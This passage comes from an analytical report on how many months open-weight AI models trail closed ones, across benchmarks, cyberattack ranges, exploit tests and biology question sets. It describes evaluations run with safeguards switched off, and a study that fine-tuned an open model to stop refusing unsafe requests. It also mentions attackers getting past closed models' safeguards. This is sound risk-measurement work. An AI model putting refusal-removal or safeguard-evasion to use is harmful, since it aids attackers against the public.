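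The suite also changes over time. In its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used Cybench and CVE-Bench for cyber skills and had no test of abstract reasoning in its table. By July 2026, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its main results and added a new exploit-writing test. That month it found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The six-month lag in July and the eight-month lag in May therefore reflect different tests as well as different models. ARC-AGI-2 was one of V4 Pro's weakest results, so removing it could shorten the lag on its own.

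Developers have far more freedom to choose flattering tests, though the scores they report can still be accurate. When Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond itself, most of its results were close to those developers had reported. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek reported 90.1% on the benchmark and CAISI got 90%. Leaving out relevant tests is a larger problem. None of the 22 benchmarks in DeepSeek's main table is a dedicated test of hacking or dangerous biology, so the three-to-six-month estimate is very weak evidence of how far V4 Pro trailed on those skills.

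Kimi K3 had the same problem three months later. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and that none tested cyber, biological or chemical skills. The model's lag differed even between independent indices. Compared with the American models just above and just below it, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On a preliminary ECI score, which scaling01 calculated from early results, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have improved quickly at both. The ECI uses a broader range of tests, including a set of very hard mathematics problems on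 which Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old closed model.

### Public and private benchmarks

Two of V4 Pro's three weak results came from benchmarks with unpublished questions. If open-weight models generally do worse on private benchmarks, lags calculated from public ones will be too short.

A 2026 analysis measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It used a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. Each lag is dated to the open-weight model's release, so the measure is backward-looking. If a model crosses several thresholds at once, each lag counts separately unless it repeats the same pair of models on the same benchmark.

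This gave about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, which makes it less likely that one odd test produced the trend. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference for the period after July 2024.

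Each lag measures how long a gap lasted before an open-weight model closed it, which isn't quite the same as how far behind the newest open-weight model is. Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind overall, but it produced a data point of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 because it was the first open-weight model to cross a threshold that closed models had crossed long before. CAISI's results on that benchmark are excluded because CAISI runs models under different settings. Including V4 Pro's 46% would have matched its highest thresholds with closed models from November 2025, giving a lag of about five months.

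The authors acknowledge several biases:

- **Luck.** Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross a threshold early through a lucky run, and the lag looks longer.
- **Missing models.** No benchmark tests every model. The authors dropped a threshold when an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the authors overruled it in some cases, always to let more data in.
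- **Hosting.** People who run private benchmarks often avoid the Chinese developers' own services, to keep their questions secret, and use other companies that host the same weights. Those companies sometimes run the models badly, which lengthens the lag, particularly on private tests.
- **Leaks.** Some "private" benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI questions have passed through companies' APIs. Both leaks would raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the lag.

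Some of the older scores also came from the developers. Most of the known biases on the private side make the lag look longer, so 8 to 10 months may be too high. But the authors speculate that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more customers to learn from and pay less attention to benchmark scores.

It is also unclear why the private lag is longer. Open-weight developers may have trained on public questions or close imitations of them. But private benchmarks also differ from public ones in content. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, so the results can't separate the effect of hiding the questions from the effect of asking harder or stranger ones.

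A benchmark with a public half and a private half gives a cleaner comparison. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. The gap was largest for OpenAI's models, which scored 8.4 points higher on the public half on average. Anthropic's averaged 4.8 points higher and open-source models 3.8, while Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower on the public half. The comparison covers few models, and *MCP-Atlas* does not present the differences as evidence of memorisation. Still, the results count against the idea that open-weight models look good only because their developers have seen the questions. DeepSeek's table gives V4 Pro's score on the public half only.

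*LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that closed benchmarks delay overfitting, the tuning of a model to one particular test, but also prevent outsiders from checking the questions. People outside CAISI can't yet tell, for example, whether PortBench is the fairest test in CAISI's suite or has some flaw that penalises V4 Pro. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a useful compromise. They wrote 820 problems, kept them all private until they had tested the first set of models, and then published 615. If a later model does unusually well on the published problems compared with the remaining 205, outsiders will have reason to suspect that it trained on the published ones.

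### How elicitation changes the result

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because their elicitation differs. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance. It covers the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, how long it may think and the machines that run it.

Prompts can change scores even on short questions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. DeepSeek also gave V4 Pro a special mathematics prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof of each answer. A developer knows which prompts suit its own model and has little reason to search as hard for prompts that suit a competitor's.

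Thinking time has a much bigger effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, DeepSeek reported 7.7% for V4 Pro with thinking turned off, 34.5% at high effort and 37.7% at maximum. On very hard mathematics problems, going from high to maximum effort raised the score from 27.4% to 38.3%. Across 22 models, Patel and colleagues found that settings such as thinking time mattered about as much as the choice of model. A fair measure of the lag therefore requires running both models at their best settings, as in CAISI's evaluation, or under the same cost limit.

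An agent's tools and prompts are together called a scaffold or harness. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold could shift GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which has models fix real software faults, by up to 11%, and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. This may explain part of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI over V4 Pro. On that benchmark, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, using an in-house scaffold, and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI got 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6, and says its scores tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. The closed model, Opus 4.6, led by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and by five points in CAISI's.

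CAISI's token budget was 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified and a million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token counts as a further 0.02 each time the model reads it. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, but rereads its notes at each step, so that its total input comes to ten million tokens. It has used 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens. A model that needs more words or more attempts to solve a task exhausts its budget sooner. A fixed budget is reasonable if the question is what a model can do at a given level of effort, but an attacker who downloads a cheap model can let it run for longer.

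Hosting errors affect open-weight models in particular, because many companies offer the same weights and some run them incorrectly. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in scores for these models. It found hosts that cut answers short or enforced lower token limits than they advertised, and one that ignored the setting for thinking time. Hosts did noticeably worse with new models than with established ones, and a new model's lag is what people most want to know. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, attributed many strange benchmark results to incorrect settings and found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts.

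CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented rather than using another host, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. That makes a serious hosting error unlikely, although GPQA-Diamond only tests science questions, and errors could still occur in an agent task with hundreds of steps.

Hosts also often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which can make a model slightly worse. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights instead of the full 16-bit ones because Z.ai seemed to serve its users that way, and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that little was lost. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that many of the published losses for much smaller open-weight models were smaller than the noise in the benchmarks. Quantisation can matter in particular cases, but it probably explains little of an eight-month lag.

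Safeguards can also distort a comparison, since a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it. For its capability tests in July 2026, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. The open-weight models had no such safeguards. Testing without them is the right choice for comparing underlying ability, but the closed models' scores may be higher than the public could obtain. CAISI did not remove the refusal training from any model's weights. A determined user can remove it from an open-weight model, so if refusals lowered GLM-5.2's score, the measured lag is longer than the one that matters for misuse.

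Most of these problems lower open-weight models' scores in independent tests and raise them in the developer's own. For V4 Pro, the two-month figure is the hardest to defend as a general lag, because it depends on DeepSeek's choice of tests and on a loose standard for a match. The eight-month figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from tests with a simple scaffold and depends heavily on a few benchmarks. The Decoder reported that V4 Pro did as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks, which would put it about five months behind. Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 is closer to DeepSeek's figure, but V4 Pro had no ECI score when Epoch AI calculated that average.

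### A checklist for published lags

1. **Check which groups the lag compares.** Chinese and American models are not the same groups as open-weight and closed ones.
2. **Find the matching rule and the dates.** Either can change the lag by months.
3. **Ask who chose the tests, and when.** A list that an independent tester fixed in advance is better evidence than one that a developer published alongside its own model.
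4. **Look for the skill in question.** A lag on mathematics and coding is weak evidence about hacking, and weaker still about biology.
5. **See how many benchmarks produce the lag.** Ideally the tester recalculates it with each benchmark left out in turn. Tests on which every model scores above 95% can be ignored.
6. **Compare public and private results.** If they differ, the private ones are usually the safer guide, provided the tester has described the questions well enough for others to judge them.
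7. **Find out who ran the open-weight model.** The tester should have reproduced at least one of the developer's scores, preferably on a long task.
8. **Compare the effort spent on each model.** This includes prompts, scaffolds, thinking time and token budgets, and whether safeguards were on. If the closed model had the better setup, the true lag is probably shorter.

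## Measuring the lag on cyberattack skills

Researchers have measured the lag more often on hacking than on any other dangerous skill. Hacking is fairly easy to test, because an attack on a practice system either succeeds or fails, and it harms nobody. Most tests are either short tasks or cyber ranges. A short task poses a single technical problem, such as exploiting a flaw in one program. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack with many steps. In mid-2026, leading open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on short tasks and, judging by average progress, about six or seven months behind on ranges.

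### AISI's short tasks and simulated company network

For its July 2026 analysis, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each possibly the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. It gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them.

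| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were then four months old. Its results were close to theirs at all four difficulty levels, so success on easy tasks wasn't offsetting failures on hard ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

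AISI chose the 70 tasks from its full suite of 96 to allow comparisons with older models. It also ran the full suite with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones, so the result is unlikely to depend on the small token budget or on which tasks AISI left out. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, where there are only eight tasks with five attempts each and a ten-point difference could easily arise by chance.

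AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database and groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

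On the range, AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run and usually averaged ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months old. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. V4 Pro's lag on the range was therefore at least seven months, compared with five on the short tasks.

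AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long operation.

AISI's main finding is that the lag has narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

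The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full run of the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The difference was much larger between DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28 per task, and Opus 4.5, at $12.50. At those prices, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the cost of running Opus 4.5 once, though the extra attempts would help only on tasks that V4 Pro sometimes solves.

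AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed from these advertised prices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the same point and cautions that AISI's lag is the time between two release dates, not the time an attacker needs to obtain a good enough substitute for the closed model. An attacker who has to rent hardware and learn to run the new model will need longer, while one who can already get past a closed model's safeguards may not need to wait at all.

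### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI reached almost the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's short-task skills that month. It judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber, compared with six months overall.

CAISI ran two current cyber benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of capture-the-flag exercises that CAISI had also used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw it has been told about into a working attack. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

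| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

ExploitBench gives partial credit. Each flaw has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program, and a model's score is the share of all the markers it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, an average of between three and four markers per flaw. A model can therefore score quite well without completing a single exploit.

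GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on both tests, and just over a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The table doesn't include Opus 4.6, which CAISI considered equal to GLM-5.2. In May, CAISI measured Opus 4.6 at 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, about seven points above GLM-5.2. The margin of error on GLM-5.2's score is about three points, so Opus 4.6 may well be somewhat better at these exercises. CAISI based its judgement on a combined score that also includes two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

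GLM-5.2's general lag was longer than its cyber lag mainly because it was further behind on software engineering. On PortBench, the private program-rewriting test, it scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. The overall score combines 15 benchmarks, including the four cyber ones, so GLM-5.2's lag on everything except cyber was probably a little longer than six months.

Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but it placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. Anyone who assumed its hacking ability was equally advanced would have underestimated the lag.

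### Kimi K3 and the effect of the metric

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to take the lead. UK AISI and CAISI assessed it jointly that July, but they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted, and they called the results preliminary. CAISI's combined cyber score for K3 was based only on ExploitBench, which made it less certain than the scores for other models.

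Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, within about ten points of GPT-5.5. But it didn't complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models completed 20 on average. A complete exploit here means arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for it two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this benchmark don't mean much.

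Kimi K3's zero successes out of 41 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below 20 out of 41. This result is hard to convert into a lag in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models before Mythos Preview could rarely develop exploits of this kind. Kimi K3 therefore seems to perform like a closed model from before April 2026 on this test, so the lag could be four months or much longer.

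On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the earlier closed-model results needed to calculate the lag. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It did so in three of its ten runs, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, from 5 February, averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3's lag depends on which of these results it has to match.

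| What counts as catching up | Closed model that sets the date | Lag when Kimi K3's weights came out, 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the range once | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 3.6 months |
| Similar average progress | Opus 4.6, 5 February | 5.7 months |
| Completing at least three runs in ten | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Unclosed after 3.6 months |

Opus 4.6 is the closest match for Kimi K3's average, though Kimi K3 got one step further. Matching it to the first closed model that scored at least as high would mean using Mythos Preview, which gives a lag of 3.6 months again. But a one-step difference is small when each average comes from ten runs, and Kimi K3 was five steps short of Mythos Preview. A straight line between the two closed models' averages puts the 17-step level in mid-February and the lag at 5.3 months. The figures for Mythos Preview come from a version AISI tested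 before release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the range in six runs out of ten.

The shorter lag, based on first completions, depends heavily on luck. If Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of completing the range on each run, it would still have failed all ten runs 35% of the time. One success in February would have lengthened the lag from 3.6 months to 5.7. Kimi K3 may also have been lucky, since a model with only a 5% chance per run has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten. The average uses every run, so one unusual result changes it less.

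A model's first completion still matters for security because an attacker can try again. With a 10% chance per run, 22 runs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert someone and make later attempts harder. The success rate is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could rely on than a single completion, which shows that the model is capable of succeeding.

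The lag also depends on who can use the closed model. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. GPT-5.5, which came out later that month, completed the range in three runs out of ten. A company without access to Mythos Preview could therefore use a closed model with this ability for about three months before it could download an open-weight one.

### Estimates from larger collections of tests

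A lag measured on one cyber range or benchmark can depend on a few tasks, so several groups have combined results from many tests. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI applies a version of its general capability index to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

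The interpretation of this figure depends on the date we count back from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August leads to January or February, around the release of Opus 4.6. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, leads to March or April, around the release of Mythos Preview, which is a much more capable model. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

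Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in early 2026, so on its indices open-weight models look further behind on cyber than in general. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI's general figure is an average over earlier models and uses its tolerant 5% rule. The content of the tests probably matters too. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure how well a model builds exploits, which was a weakness of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while CAISI's overall score includes PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. It is unsafe to assume that the cyber lag is always shorter or always longer than the general lag.

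The Cyber ECI isn't an independent check on the other estimates, because its data include AISI's short tasks and ranges, ExploitBench, and two sets of results from the company Lyptus Research. It also barely measures skill at finding flaws in source code, because the best models already scored near the maximum on every public test of that skill that Epoch AI knew of.

Lyptus Research estimated the lag from time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best closed models in the study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with time horizons of about three hours, so the estimate predates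 Mythos Preview.

Time horizons let us convert a lag into a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a model *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag also happens to be 5.7 months, so the factor is two. When the best closed models could handle three-hour tasks, open-weight models could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

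The token budget made an even bigger difference. GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, which is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the same rate. If open-weight models gained as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for the whole lag by spending more on computing. The low prices of these models make that attractive. But more tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

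AISI also uses time horizons, but with a stricter success rate of 80%. In February 2026, it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then solved nearly all of its longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI has just six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and says that some of the latest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure. When open-weight models reach the same limit, they will appear to have caught up on these tasks even if closed models are still better.

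The longest estimate comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research (finding, proving and fixing flaws in software). *SoK* collected scores on twelve security benchmarks for every open-weight and closed model that had set a record among models of its kind since 2024. It fitted a trend line to each group and found that open-weight models reached the same scores about 8 months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. The data include the earlier period in which AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so it isn't surprising that the average lag is longer than in AISI's 2026 tests.

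Lbath and colleagues also recorded when an AI system first searched real software for flaws without human help and most of its reports were correct. A system from the security company XBOW did so around June 2025, when 72% of its 886 resolved reports were genuine. The first open-weight example came 9.9 months later, in April 2026, when the Chrome project confirmed flaws that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported. For reports as accurate as a human expert's, the delay was 13.7 months.

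Lbath and colleagues treat both figures as upper limits, because they depend on when somebody used a model and published the result. Kimi K2.5 came out two or three months before the Chrome reports. The figures also rest on very few cases. Leaving out the earliest source for either kind of model changes the 9.9-month figure to between 7.8 and 15.9 months.

### Why the lag is longer on long operations

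Only AISI has published short-task and range lags for the same open-weight models. Both models had a longer lag on the range.

| Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | Kimi K3 | 5.7 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
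| The Last Ones, average progress | DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 7 months |

That evidence covers only two models, but tests by the security company Irregular show a similar pattern. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tests. The model did well on Atomic Tasks, which are self-contained technical problems. It was also the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, where an attack has several stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of those challenges but never a whole one. Kimi K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, but did not solve any of its challenges.

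CyScenarioBench gives another rough estimate of the lag. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored 0%. The best closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed about four to seven months later, depending on what counts as "early". As with The Last Ones, a first success doesn't mean Kimi K3 was as reliable as the best closed models. By then, Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs and its successor, Mythos 5, had completed 36.7%.

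Irregular thinks the remaining gap is more about reliability than basic security knowledge. In a long operation, a model has to keep track of what it has found on the network, recover when an approach fails, and turn partial progress into a finished result. Kimi K3 did this more consistently than GLM-5.2, but the best closed models were still clearly ahead.

Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. In a 32-step attack, a model with a 93% chance of success at each step would complete about 10% of its runs, while one with a 99% chance would complete about 72%. These rates are close to those of Kimi K3 and the best closed models, respectively, on The Last Ones. A test of single steps would show a difference of only six percentage points. This is a rough picture, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can get stuck repeatedly at the same one, as GLM-5.2 did.

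This arithmetic explains why the score gap is wider on long operations, but it doesn't fully explain why the lag is longer. If GLM-5.2 were exactly as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would match Opus 4.6 on the range too, and its lag would be four months on both tests. There are two likely reasons its lag is longer on the range. One is that open-weight models are weaker at planning and recovering from mistakes, which short tasks hardly test. The other is that GLM-5.2 is slightly less reliable than Opus 4.6 at everything. The difference would be too small to notice on short tasks, so the two models would count as equal, but it would be obvious over 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 would match an older closed model instead.

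If the second reason is correct, the four-month lag on short tasks is partly due to tests that can't separate similar models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled at one point, which fits the first reason better. This doesn't settle the question, because AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long operation going.

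The longer lag on full exploits may already have shrunk. Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits on ExploitBench. Two months later, in September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al.) compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview.

The range results better reflect the threat defenders face, since a real intrusion usually takes many steps. The short-task lag is the safer guide for skills that are dangerous on their own, such as turning a newly announced flaw into an attack on unpatched machines. Neither kind of test covers a well-defended network. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but nobody yet knows whether open-weight models would trail by more or less on those.

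## Measuring the lag on biological, chemical and autonomous capabilities

AISI cautions that its cyber result does not apply to other capabilities, and researchers have compared open-weight and closed models much less often on biology or autonomous work than on cyber. In the few biology comparisons since 2025, the lag ranges from about one month to more than seven months. In the last usable comparison on autonomy, from November 2025, the lag was about eight months. There are hardly any comparable scores on chemical weapons.

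### What the biology tests measure

Testers cannot let a model make a pathogen, so biology tests measure abilities that would help a person make one. Most consist of questions about laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, wrote four question sets that have been used to test both open-weight and closed models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports results on all four for its open-weight model Beam and 12 other open-weight models.

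| Test | Subject | Questions used for Beam | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory methods | 200 | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), text only | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 107 | 21% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with pathogens of special concern | 100 | 31% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Rare knowledge that few specialists have | 96 | 14% |

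WCB requires written answers. On the other three tests, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Random guessing on a question with ten statements would succeed about once in a thousand tries, so a score of 50% is high. Even the weakest of the 13 models beat the expert reference on MBCT and HPCT, so beating experts on those tests no longer distinguishes one model from another. A model that beats the experts may still be unable to guide someone through an experiment.

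Human uplift trials, which test how far people get with a task when given a model, come closer to answering that question. In Reflection's trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned 56 of the Kimi K3 group's 66 points, and the other nine averaged 1.1.

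Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros suggest that the task was still too hard for most of them. But everyone in the trial had a model, so it can't show how much either model added, and a single score of 56 is hard to dismiss when the concern is rare individuals. The trial also didn't include a closed model, so it can't measure the lag.

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to leave closed models out of their comparisons. Reflection's release decision depended on marginal risk, the danger Beam would add beyond that of models people could already download. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise compares another open-weight model with open models of similar ability, and finds it no better than they are on two tests of laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. Such comparisons help developers decide whether to release a particular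 model, but they can't show how far open-weight models as a group trail closed ones.

### Biology scores that allow a lag to be calculated

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, similar to those of two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 47 days after GPT-5.2 and 64 days after Opus 4.5, which suggests a lag of 1.5 to 2.1 months. The true lag could easily be longer, because an older closed model might have done just as well. On the ECI, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass o3, which had been out for more than nine months. Given that gap in general ability, Kimi K2.5 may look level with the closed models on dual-use tests because the tests don't separate strong models well.

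OpenAI made a more thorough comparison before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars could make the model. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained it to answer biology questions with a web browser, using material from experts as well as laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

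On SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April 2025, 111 days before gpt-oss, so the lag on these tests was 3.6 months. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three, so by that measure the lag was longer than 3.6 months.

This comparison favoured the open-weight side because OpenAI didn't give o3 the extra biology training, though it did use a version without trained refusals. The 3.6 months is best read as the lag for an attacker who can do serious training of their own. Other open-weight models might also have improved with the extra biology training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst those models could do.

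A comparison for 2026 has to combine separate sets of results. In April, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds scores for OpenAI's next flagship, which selected organisations could use from 26 June. The open-weight scores come from Reflection.

| Test | Best open-weight score | Closed scores | Implied lag |
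|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | Kimi K3, 59.3% | GPT-5.5, 56.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol, about 60% | 1.0 to 3.1 months |
| WCB | Kimi K3, 47.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 63.2% of the questions it answered | At least 7.5 months |
| HPCT | Beam, 61% | GPT-5.5, 64.7% | GPT-5.5's level unclosed after at least six months |
| VCT | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | GPT-5.5, 52.0% (with images) | Not comparable |

On MBCT, GPT-5.5 had the best score of any model that SecureBio had tested and that answered most of the questions. Kimi K3 beat it, and its weights came out on 27 July, 95 days after GPT-5.5's release. The first closed model known to have scored at least as high as Kimi K3 was GPT-5.6 Sol, released 31 days before Kimi K3's weights. The lag is therefore 3.1 months if measured from GPT-5.5, which Kimi K3 beat, or 1.0 months if measured from GPT-5.6 Sol, which at least matched Kimi K3.

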